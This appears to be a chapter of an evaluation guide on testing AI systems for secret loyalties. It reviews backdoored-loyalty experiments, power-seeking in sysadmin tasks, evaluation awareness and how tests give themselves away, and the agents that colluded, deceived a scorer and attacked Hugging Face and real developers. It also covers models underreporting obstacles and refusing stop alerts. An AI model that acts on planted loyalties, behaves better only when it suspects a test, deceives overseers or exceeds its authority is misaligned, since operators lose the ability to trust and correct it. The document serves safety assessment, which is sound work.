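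They also ran 20 Petri audits of each model at each level. The loyal behaviour never appeared at the first three levels, and the judge gave trained and untrained models similar scores at the first four. At level 5, Petri's instructions named A and had the auditor play angry, disillusioned supporters who were ready to take extreme action. By hand count, the loyal behaviour appeared at this level in 40 per cent of audits of the smallest model, 50 per cent for the middle one and 40 per cent for the largest.

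The untrained 1.5-billion-weight model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of audits, more often than its trained counterpart. A small model with weak safeguards may go along with an angry user whoever the user supports, so even a high rate of helping A does not show loyalty to A.

To separate the two, Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 audits of the 7-billion-weight model with four other politicians in A's place. A stood out on three of Petri's four scores. With the static methods, 18 per cent of 50 completions revealed a loyalty to A, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for the others, although the error ranges overlap. At level 4, where the loyalty rarely appeared, there was no meaningful difference in the Petri comparison.

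An assessor also needs to compare A both with politicians who resemble A and with politicians who don't. A fourth, less selective model behaved loyally in 19 of 100 conversations about politicians other than A, or perhaps 13 after allowing for the judge's errors. It did so mostly for politicians who resembled A, with 9 of 17 conversations for one of them and none of 11 for a politician who didn't. An assessor who compared A only with the second politician would conclude that the model was loyal to A alone. If she used only the first, she might see little difference and conclude that it was not specially loyal to anybody.

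In principle, an auditor who lacks this knowledge can try every candidate principal with every plausible activating condition. With 50 principals, 40 conditions and 20 audits of each pair, she would need 40,000 audits, plus any for the comparisons. Lamerton and Roger consider this search too expensive even for a moderately broad list and recommend starting with the most likely candidates. A large developer could perhaps afford it, but it would work only if the right condition were among the 40.

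Searching the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger trained three more models on data in which only about one in 8, one in 16 or one in 32 conversations was planted. These models were still loyal in 56 to 65 per cent of suitable conversations, but at level 4 no static method caught any of them more than once in 30 attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then rated how concerning 100 randomly chosen conversations from each dataset were as training material. Of the conversations with the top rating, 5 of 7, 3 of 5 and 1 of 3 respectively were planted, and finding one would be enough to start an investigation.

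These counts are tiny, and conversations that encourage political violence are easy to recognise. Other researchers have passed traits to models through innocent-looking data, which this monitoring might miss. The power company's assessor would also have to persuade the developer to let her, or somebody she trusts, see the data. Lamerton and Roger did not inspect the models' internals. AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden behaviours, lets researchers compare that approach with behavioural methods.

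### Power-seeking in an ordinary job

A system can also put its own position ahead of its operator's interests without serving an outside principal. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (July 2026) tested for this by giving models a job much like the one at the power company. Each model administered a sandboxed Linux computer and could run any command. The tasks were routine, such as securing remote logins or creating a user who could only read certain files. Each task had an honest solution but also gave the model a chance to gain something it did not need, for example by adding its own key to the administrator's account.

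The researchers counted a model's behaviour as power-seeking if it acquired resources, evaded oversight or resisted termination beyond what the task required. They tested seven models under four conditions. The instructions contained a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of its tests, a warning that somebody would review its work for shortcuts, both or neither. Each model did a series of ten tasks ten times under each condition, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

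An automated judge flagged 51 tasks, or 1.8 per cent, and human reviewers upheld 40 of these. The corrected rates were:

| Model | Power-seeking, share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% |

The conditions made no clear difference. The judge flagged 14 of 700 tasks with neither threat nor warning, 7 with the threat alone, 15 with the warning alone and 15 with both.

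More than half of the 40 cases came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and many of these may have resulted from confusion. The model could see a list of coming tasks and often started the next one without instructions, guessing what it involved. For this assessment, that behaviour is closer to error than to a wish for power, although an operator would have to guard against it whatever its cause. Grok 4 Fast had the cleanest record partly because it gave up early on hard tasks.

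The low rates are accurate only if the judge missed very few cases. Azarm and colleagues checked a sample of the 2,749 tasks the judge had passed, found no mistakes, and assumed that there were none in the rest. If the judge had wrongly passed 1 per cent of them, there would be about 27 more cases and the overall rate would rise from 1.4 to 2.4 per cent. The researchers also told Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek power in 40 runs, and the judge caught every one. Subtle power-seeking that nobody asked for could be harder to catch.

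The result most relevant to loyalty was not part of the power-seeking score. Partway through the work, the researchers sent the model a security alert telling it to abandon its task. The alert included a code mentioned in the model's original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of these alerts, arguing that an attacker might have stolen the code. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 per cent of runs and asked for a signed message.

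An operator who needs the system to stop could call this disloyal, but an employee who gets an unverified message to leave the control room and refuses may be protecting the employer. The models also had some reason to doubt the alert, because it arrived as an ordinary user message. A scenario about obedience tests loyalty only if the subject can tell who has authority.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

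In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company confirmed that it did so because the model did not meet its safety and alignment standards, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In internal tests, the model had sometimes gone beyond its authorised work without checking back, and had not always reported accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

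Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off that OpenAI faced. GPT-6.1 Astra was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, but a model that persists may also go beyond the limits of its instructions.

The press reports give these reasons but no scores. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the original *Wall Street Journal* story did not name. The reports also do not say whether OpenAI had set its bar before it saw the results. An outsider can't tell from them how much worse the model was, or whether another developer would have released it.

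OpenAI had published more about the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model obeys restrictions, heeds warnings and avoids deceiving users when a search tool is broken. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also describes a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

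A different test put the two models in the opposite order. Mint reports that the UK's AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. Such attacks reach a target through software it relies on. Staying within scope in one situation evidently did not carry over to the other, so the zero in OpenAI's announcement is not a general measure of whether the model respects limits.

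In November OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the models that followed. According to a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. So OpenAI accepted some decline in honest reporting when it released them.

The GPT-6.1 decision shows that a developer will sometimes give up a release because of how a model behaves rather than what it can do. But the reported faults were general, and a model that stayed within its limits for everyone except ministry A could pass the same tests.

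### How likely secret loyalties are

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often secret loyalties occur. Kwon and colleagues cite one case from a deployed model. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended and said it arose from the model's knowledge of who had made it. The model favoured one person's opinions without telling users, but the case is not evidence of a deliberate attack.

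Those who take the threat seriously argue mainly that opportunities for it exist. Kwon and colleagues point out that models already work on classified military networks, write large amounts of software and help to develop their successors, so hidden influence over them is becoming more valuable. Researchers have separately shown that outsiders can tamper with training data at modest cost and that hidden behaviours can survive safety training. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* adds that public scrutiny and market pressure can restrain an open loyalty but not a secret one. Lamerton and Roger are two of the research agenda's ten authors, so their experiment is not independent of the call for more research.

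A loyalty might also arise by accident. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests that "advance the interests of the CEO" is a simple goal for a model that knows which company made it, and that loyalty to one's makers is common in the human writing that models learn from. Such a loyalty would be less dangerous if no principal wanted it, since an honest chief executive would report it. But if accidental loyalties were common, deliberate ones would be easier to disguise.

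The same essay gives the main arguments on the other side. An attacker has to get past the developer's controls and may leave traces in logs and data. The threat of losing his career or freedom can deter him, but it cannot deter a training process that goes wrong by itself. He also has to solve a version of the alignment problem, because a model with a slightly different goal from the one he intended might turn against him too. If instilling a precise goal is very hard, this should discourage careful attackers. According to the essay, it probably would not discourage all of them, since some people might accept a 90 per cent risk of losing control for a 10 per cent chance of a loyal superintelligence.

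Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how hard it is to give a model a precise loyalty. Lamerton and Roger's models kept to the intended politician and the intended kind of user, which suggests that a narrow loyalty is not very hard to plant. But these models only encouraged certain users to do certain things. Kwon's *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* distinguishes subtle favouritism from strategic reasoning in pursuit of a principal's interests. Nobody has shown that an attacker could reliably instil such strategic reasoning.

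Attackers may also be waiting for more capable models. *Secretly loyal AIs* argues that a loyalty in Claude 4 Opus, a 2025 model, would have gained an attacker nothing valuable because the model was not capable enough to make use of it. On this view, a malicious actor would wait until models could stage a coup, pass the loyalty on to their successors or persuade people with superhuman skill. If so, the absence of known attacks on earlier models is weak evidence about later ones.

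The argument applies less well to the power company. A ministry that wants to black out one district needs only a model that will send a file or open a breaker at the right moment, not one that can stage a coup. The experiments so far suggest that such a narrow loyalty is feasible, but they don't show whether anyone has planted one in this system. With a limited budget, the assessor would do best to use most of her runs to test for loyalty to parties that had both a reason to want it and some access to the model, its training data or the people who adapted it.

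## When the subject behaves differently because it is being tested

The assessor's runs are informative only if the system treats her scenarios as it would treat real situations. This assumption failed with Volkswagen's diesel cars. Their software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel to detect an official emissions test, and turned the emissions controls fully on only then. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratories' measurements were correct, but they couldn't be used to predict emissions in traffic. Researchers discovered the discrepancy by fitting measuring equipment to some of the cars and driving them.

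A language model can behave in a similar way without anyone having planned it. The literature calls this evaluation awareness, a term that covers both a subject's recognition that it is being tested and any behaviour that depends on signs of a test. Suppose the power company's system recognises a share a of the assessor's tests. It leaks the relay settings at rate p when it recognises a test and at rate q when it doesn't. Then

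leak rate in the tests = a × p + (1 − a) × q

Suppose a system recognises a share a of its tests, and leaks at rate p when it recognises a test and at rate q when it doesn't. In real use it seldom suspects a test, so its leak rate is close to q. If a is 80 per cent, p is 1 per cent and q is 10 per cent, the assessor measures a leak rate of 2.8 per cent, but the company using the system gets a rate of about 10 per cent. If p and q are equal, recognition doesn't bias the measurement. But p can also exceed q, because a system that takes a scenario for a game may do things in it that it would never do to real people.

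The formula has no term for whether the system mentions the test. The system's remarks help the assessor only as evidence about *a*, and they are poor evidence if the system often recognises a test without saying so.

### How a test gives itself away

Invented situations tend to be too tidy. The replica of the control network may carry no traffic at night. Its staff may have names like John Smith and write emails only about relay settings, and the ministry's official may ask for a secret a minute after the system comes across it. Models are also trained on a great deal of text about testing, including published benchmarks and papers on how researchers build them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Needham and colleagues that leading models, when asked, could tell records of tests from records of real use with accuracy well above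 chance. It also cites a 2026 finding by Deckenbach and colleagues that models trained on information about how tests are designed may behave more safely when tested, even if they never mention a test.

A disloyal system would not have to be sure it was being tested to behave well. Suppose that getting caught would be 100 times as bad for it as one successful leak would be good. It then does better to act loyally whenever it puts the chance of a test above 1 in 101, so a faint suspicion is enough to spoil the assessor's result. The company can use the same reasoning after deployment. If it keeps mixing test messages into ordinary traffic, and the system can't pick them out, a disloyal system that weighs the risk should behave well all the time. This would not work on a system that has no plan and has merely learned to respond differently to text that looks like a test.

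### Recognising a test and mentioning it

To measure recognition, researchers either ask the model whether a text comes from a test or look for the difference in its activations. In June 2026 Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, did both with 11 openly available models, using the same 400 items, half from tests and half from real use. An activation classifier gave each item a score. The measure of its success is the chance that it puts a randomly chosen test item and a randomly chosen real one in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5. Five of the models show the range:

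| Model | Classifier's success | Correct answers when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 0.873 | 50.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.586 | 50.7% |

For most models, a classifier reading the activations separated tests from real use better than the model's own answers did. An assessor who only asked the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model would have concluded that it could not tell the difference. But the comparison favours the classifier, because Manek reports its result from the best-performing layer, and ranking two items is easier than giving a definite answer about one. The smallest Llama model also gave a usable answer to only 60 per cent of the items.

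Manek did not find the steady growth in recognition with model size that earlier work had suggested. Within the Gemma family both measures fell as the models got larger, and within Qwen they went up and down. None of these models has more than 32 billion weights, so the results are a weak guide to the largest systems, but they give the assessor a reason not to guess a system's awareness from its size.

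Researchers usually measure how often models mention a test by having another language model read the output. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave six open models 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark, three times each. A judge scored every reply from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (adapting to the test strategically). At least 93.9 per cent of each model's replies scored 0. Yet in all six models, a classifier at the best layer scored more than 0.7 on Manek's measure at telling benchmark prompts from real conversations.

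The correlation between the two signals across prompts also never exceeded 0.19, about what a random direction in the activations would give. So a prompt that looked very test-like inside the model was hardly more likely than any other to make it mention a test. When Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations of four models towards the "test" side, the average score rose by between 0.2 and 1.5 points in three of them, while the fourth responded erratically. That suggests some causal connection, but the pushes were up to about as large as the activations themselves, far beyond what happens in normal operation. They also cite Devbunova's warning that such classifiers may partly detect a prompt's format.

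Training seems to make models mention tests more often. One of the models, Olmo 3 with 32 billion weights, has public versions from successive stages of training. The share of its replies with any sign of awareness that it was being tested rose from 0.9 per cent in the earliest version to 3.4 per cent after training on example conversations, and to 6.1 per cent in the version trained to reason at length. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had reported a steeper rise in September 2025. During experimental training at OpenAI, the share of test runs in which the model's reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent.

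How often a model says it is being tested depends so much on the scenario that no single figure describes a model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it was in a test in 71 per cent of the staged blackmail runs described earlier, which were far more theatrical than an honesty quiz. According to Heidari and colleagues, a 2026 system card from Anthropic records that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator did not consider its own tests reliable.

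### Whether recognition changes conduct

The evidence on whether p differs from q is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* summarises much of it. Abdelnabi and Salem found in 2025 that strengthening or weakening a model's internal sense of being tested changed its behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Apollo Research and OpenAI edited a model's written reasoning to add or remove remarks about a test, and this changed how often it acted covertly. Aranguri and Bloom found in 2026 that models often behaved more safely in runs with such remarks, but Knecht and colleagues edited the reasoning of open models and found small effects at most.

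Some of this disagreement may arise because researchers treat all suspicion of a test as one thing. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, sorted one open model's remarks about being tested by the purpose it stated for the test. The model, Qwen3-32B, complied with risky requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries. They then inserted such remarks at the start of the model's reasoning in runs where it had not mentioned a test, and ten of the 11 remarks moved compliance in the expected direction. For the power company, this means the system might attack the replica eagerly because the exercise looks like a test of skill, and refuse the ministry's letter because that looks like a test of loyalty. Neither response would show how the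 system behaves when it does not suspect a test.

A model may also misbehave in a test because it thinks the researcher wants it to. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) strengthened features connected with sycophancy in gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, and separately strengthened features connected with scheming. Both changes raised evaluation awareness by similar amounts. So if a model notices a test and then misbehaves, an assessor could mistake sycophancy for scheming and overestimate the danger.

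### Making tests harder to recognise

The simplest remedy is to write more realistic test scenarios. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite test prompts until an activation classifier rated them as more like real use, while keeping the task the same. Across the models they tried, honest answers became about 5 per cent more common and deceptive ones about 12 per cent less common. The original prompts had therefore made the models look worse, whereas most people fear that evaluation awareness makes models look better.

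When an automated auditor such as Petri writes the scenario, its own instructions can make the scene contrived. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes one way to fix this. The auditor's original instructions were to get the target to sabotage a task in secret, and to convince the target that the task was against its interests. AISI made a version with less pressure by removing these instructions and telling the auditor to treat the task as an ordinary exercise. But an auditor that stops pressuring the target will seldom reach the conflicts of interest that a loyalty test needs.

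Testers have to invent much less if they replay real conversations. OpenAI described one such method in December 2025. Its researchers remove personal details from past ChatGPT conversations, cut off the last reply, and score the one a new model writes in its place. The conversation up to that point is real, so little in it can reveal a test. Using this method, they found that GPT-5.1 was using its web browser as a calculator and then behaving as though it had searched for something, a fault that a scenario writer would probably not have thought of.

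Replaying past traffic is harder with systems that act. When the new system runs a command that the old one did not, there is no record of what the computer would have returned, so testers have to invent the output. Past traffic also contains only situations that have already occurred. The power company could replay six months of maintenance requests without finding a letter from ministry A.

An assessor can also tell the system that it is not being tested. The model in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* is a planted-trait model, trained to produce a marker when it recognises a test, so the researchers could label every reply without relying on the model's own remarks. The statement "this is not an evaluation" almost eliminated the marker and worked better than changing the model's activations. However, a marker trained to follow signs of a test may respond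 to an explicit denial more readily than real suspicion would, and the denial might itself make a wary system suspicious.

The remaining remedy is to find a direction in the model's internal activations that separates "this is a test" from "this is real", and push the model away from the test side while it works. Hua and colleagues tried this in 2025 on a model they had trained to add a certain kind of annotation to its code only when it thought it was being tested. Pushing its activations towards real use made it leave the annotations out, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. They calculated the direction from the model before this training, so the method did not depend on knowing what the model would be trained to do.

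The effects are smaller and less regular on traits that nobody planted. In the staged blackmail runs, suppressing Sonnet 4.5's sense of being tested led to only occasional attempts. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tried the method on a 49-billion-weight version of Llama and scored how strongly the model favours its own survival. Suppressing the sense of being tested left the score nearly unchanged, while strengthening it lowered the score from 56.7 to 39.9 per cent. Only 0.8 per cent of the model's replies contained words associated with a test beforehand, so there may have been little awareness to suppress. The score was not low because the model was hiding something from its testers, since suppression should then have raised it.

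The method needs access to the weights, and strong pushes can break a model, as when Qwen3-32B returned empty replies in some of Heidari and colleagues' runs. Zhuang and Aranguri's work suggests a less visible failure. A developer might report halving the model's remarks about tests when it had mostly removed remarks about tests of skill and left the suspicion of a safety test intact. The assessor should therefore count the two kinds of remark separately before and after applying the method.

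### The attack on Hugging Face

None of these remedies shows whether a system will later behave outside the corrected test as it did inside. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 offer some evidence, because in both, systems under test acted on the real world.

In early July OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, models that work on their own over many steps, on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and submit a secret string as proof. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken that way. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most were copies of an unreleased research model, and about 5 per cent were GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI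 then let three people from AI safety organisations, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spend six days on its premises. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

METR came to think that most of the agents wanted something other than the benchmark's solutions, partly because of how they behaved. OpenAI had at first reported that they wanted to steal the solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret string for any task, so an agent that wanted only the answer could have submitted it and stopped. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject a string obtained in the wrong way. (OpenAI ran no such check.) Before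 the attack, they spent most of their joint effort on ways to deceive this scorer. One of the main coordinators seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face after finding nothing there that would help with the deception.

METR's other evidence is the agents' written reasoning, which it could read in about 1,300 transcripts. It took the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and had an AI model label every reason that each of them gave:

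| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

The first two rows, at 97 and 89, are too close to show from the labels alone which motive mattered more. METR also had the model pick a main motive for each agent. The model chose the scorer for about 60 per cent of agents and solutions or records for about 30 per cent, though METR thinks the two were often hard to tell apart. Much of the argument therefore has to rest on the agents' conduct, which fits the scorer better because they already had the answers.

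METR lists several weaknesses in this inference. Its staff had no time to check the labels in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol assigned the labels, although it had taken part in the attack itself and tended to adopt the point of view of whatever agent it was reading about. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained records that the agents had falsified, apparently as small trials. OpenAI had also locked the research model away, so nobody could run it again with one circumstance changed, which is the usual way to decide between two motives.

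The written reasoning is still unusually good evidence because it was unguarded. Agents planned in plain words how to tamper with the record of their actions, and seem not to have expected anyone to score the reasoning itself. Many also knew they were acting outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another agent judged the activity malicious and kept out of it, but such doubts rarely changed what an agent did. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling a human, and none that told one.

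In the terms used for the power company, these agents put their own scores and each other's interests ahead of their operator's interests. Some gave up their chance of passing so that others could learn how the scorer worked. That resembles loyalty, but the assessor's rival explanations should be considered here too. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated other agents' messages as instructions.

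Every one of these agents knew it was being tested and misbehaved anyway. How they misbehaved depended on how they thought the test would be scored. An assessor who has read that models behave better when they notice a test should not expect the same of a system that cares mainly about passing.

### The 122 runs at the AI Security Institute

AISI found similar conduct in its own laboratory on 28 July. It was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them, with the developers' anti-hacking filters switched off and open access to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, which occurred in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and posed as several people to win the approval of its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting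 harm. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI's technical report calls this case the clearest example the institute had seen of sustained and possibly deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
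| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used accounts and material that earlier ones had left behind. The nine runs were therefore not independent trials, so the 21 per cent in the table is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 does this in such tasks.

AISI could not establish whether the agent thought it was in a test. In the reasoning that AISI published, the agent considered whether GitHub, the website where the project's code is kept, was real, and wrote that "it seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real." Yet it seems to have decided that the developers it was dealing with were part of the exercise, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. If so, p was larger than q here, since the agent deceived real people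 because it thought they were part of a test. It may also have settled on that answer because it was convenient. A confused agent should behave better once it knows that the people are real, but one that reasons its way to convenient beliefs may not.

AISI gives several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it seem to have no legitimate solution, but the agent also went out of bounds in runs where it had everything it needed. Nobody had told the agent to leave outsiders alone, because that had not seemed necessary with earlier models.

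### Whether earlier tests had predicted this

Earlier evidence had pointed to this kind of conduct. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tests in June. The Decoder notes that METR's Frontier Risk Report had by then documented dozens of incidents across the large AI companies. OpenAI's researchers told METR that the models involved had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. On 26 June, an agent using one of these boards gained administrator rights over an internal OpenAI system. The company paused some tests, repaired the fault and resumed testing on 7 July, four days before the attack began.

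AISI was surprised by its agents' targets, and says it did not anticipate the extent or severity of what they did. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The clearest warnings had come from agents' behaviour during training and internal work, but the scenario designers did not act on them in time.

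Tests of conduct in ordinary jobs would not have helped much. In the *SysAdmin* study, every task had an honest solution and each model worked alone. Many of the OpenAI agents had an impossible task, several days to work on it and hundreds of other agents to talk to. If the power company's system will ever face those conditions, the assessor has to include them in her tests. She could give it a replica with no usable weakness, let it run for a week beside other copies of itself, and watch what it tries when it runs out of permitted options.

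Hindsight also makes the warnings look stronger than they were. Cheating on benchmarks was common in 2026, and most of it led to nothing worse. Nobody has published a count of how often such signs appeared and nothing followed, which we would need to judge how well they predict serious misconduct. Both incidents happened during tests with some protections switched off, and AISI reports no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. The incidents show what these models will do to real targets under such conditions, but not how often a customer's system would do the same.

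The power company can measure how well the test results match the system's behaviour in service. Before the company connects the system, the assessor writes down the rates she expects, for instance that the system will exceed its authority in no more than 1 of every 1,000 maintenance jobs. The company then logs the jobs and has people check a random sample, plus every job in which the system met an obstacle. If the random sample contains 3,000 jobs and the rate is 1 in 1,000, the checkers should find about three violations in it. If they find ten, which would be very unlikely at that rate, the company should cut back the system's access while the assessor works out what her scenarios left out.

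## What a clean record of tests proves

Suppose the power company's system gets through all its loyalty tests without leaking anything. The company wants to know how small a risk it now runs, and the assessor can begin by counting. If the system leaks with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. She looks for the p at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

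(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded. For 30 clean trials, the rule gives 10 per cent and the exact value is 9.5 per cent. The results of 0 out of 30 in the audits of planted loyalties therefore rule out only rates above 9.5 per cent.

This figure is a 95 per cent upper bound. A system with a higher rate would leak at least once in more than 95 out of 100 such series of tests. The chance that this system's rate is below the bound also depends on how likely a leak seemed before the tests, so it isn't necessarily 95 per cent.

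If the company gives the system 50,000 jobs a year, the bounds look like this:

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the rate | Bad acts a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | about 4,750 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 5 |

The true rate may be far lower, since a system that never leaks also produces a clean record. But if a single bad act could black out a district, the company might want a less than 10 per cent chance of even one in a year. The assessor would need about 1.4 million clean trials to show that by counting alone.

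She also has to be careful what she counts as a trial. Suppose she ran 1,000 trials by sending the same 20 letters 50 times each. If the system nearly always treats a given letter the same way, she has effectively tested only 20 letters, and her bound for letters in general is about 14 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent.

Most importantly, the bound holds only for situations like those she tested. If 2 per cent of the company's real jobs are unlike anything in her tests, then 3,000 clean trials are compatible with an overall rate of about 2.1 per cent, because the record puts no limit on what the system does in those jobs.

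### How far a pass should lower suspicion

A system with a secret loyalty may reveal it at different rates in tests and in use. So the assessor also needs to ask how much a pass should lower her suspicion that the system has such a loyalty.

Imagine 1,000 systems like this one, of which 50 are disloyal, so that her suspicion starts at 5 per cent. Her test catches 40 per cent of disloyal systems and never accuses a loyal one. It therefore catches 20 of the 50, while the other 30 pass along with all 950 loyal systems. The chance that a system is disloyal given that it passed is

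30 / (30 + 950) ≈ 3.1 per cent

A test that catches no disloyal systems leaves the figure at 5 per cent, however long and expensive it is. Petri's audits of the planted loyalty resembled one or the other of these two cases, depending on whether the auditor knew the principal and the trigger.

Whether repeating the test helps depends on why it misses 60 per cent of the disloyal systems. If each disloyal system has a 40 per cent chance of being caught each time, a second pass lowers the chance that a passing system is disloyal to 1.9 per cent, and ten passes lower it to 0.03 per cent. But if the test can't trigger disloyal behaviour in the missed systems, the same 30 will pass every time, and the chance will stay at 3.1 per cent even after a thousand passes. An assessor who treated the passes as independent would then be badly overconfident.

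The starting figure of 5 per cent is invented, and the result depends on it. If we start at 1 per cent, one pass lowers the figure to 0.6 per cent, and if we start at 20 per cent, one pass lowers it to 13 per cent. Two people who agree about the test can therefore disagree about whether to connect the system.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Real tests also wrongly flag loyal people, which is a serious problem when disloyalty is rare. The best-known worked example is about the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers a group of 10,000 government employees that includes 10 spies. It assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning the test would rate a randomly chosen spy as more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90 per cent of the time.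 The council thought real polygraph screening was unlikely to be that accurate.

The examiner can set the threshold for failing low, to catch most spies, or high, to spare loyal employees:

| Threshold and result | Spies | Loyal employees | Chance that someone with this result is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: fail | 8 | 1,598 | about 1 in 200 |
| Low: pass | 2 | 8,392 | about 1 in 4,200 |
| High: fail | 2 | 39 | about 1 in 20 |
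| High: pass | 8 | 9,951 | about 1 in 1,250 |

Before the test, the chance that any one employee was a spy was 1 in 1,000, and a pass at the high threshold barely changes that chance. The test at that threshold classifies over 99.5 per cent of the employees correctly, but a test that passed everyone would classify 99.9 per cent correctly.

The National Research Council found that the base rate, the share of guilty people among those tested, affects this trade-off far more than the test's accuracy or the choice of threshold. If 5,000 of 10,000 criminal suspects are guilty, between 83 and 98 per cent of those who fail the same test are guilty. Among the employees, between 0.5 and 5 per cent of those who fail are guilty. The council warns against taking these numbers literally, because they rest on a simple statistical model chosen for convenience, but it expects any credible model to give results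 of the same order.

The assessor meets the same problem if she tests one system for loyalty to 200 parties. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for each party, she should expect two false accusations even if the system is loyal to none of them. As the council points out, doctors often follow an imperfect screening test with a more accurate one, but the polygraph has no such follow-up. The assessor is better placed than the polygraph examiner because she can run the same system again on fresh scenarios, changing only the accused party, and most false alarms should disappear.

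A pass is harder to follow up than a fail, since nothing distinguishes the two spies among the 8,394 people who passed at the low threshold. The spies who matter most may also fail less often than the table suggests. All 57 studies behind the council's accuracy estimate concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, and the council worried that serious spies would have the motive and the means to learn countermeasures. A detection rate measured on models with planted traits has the same weakness, because an attacker can prepare a system against the published tests.

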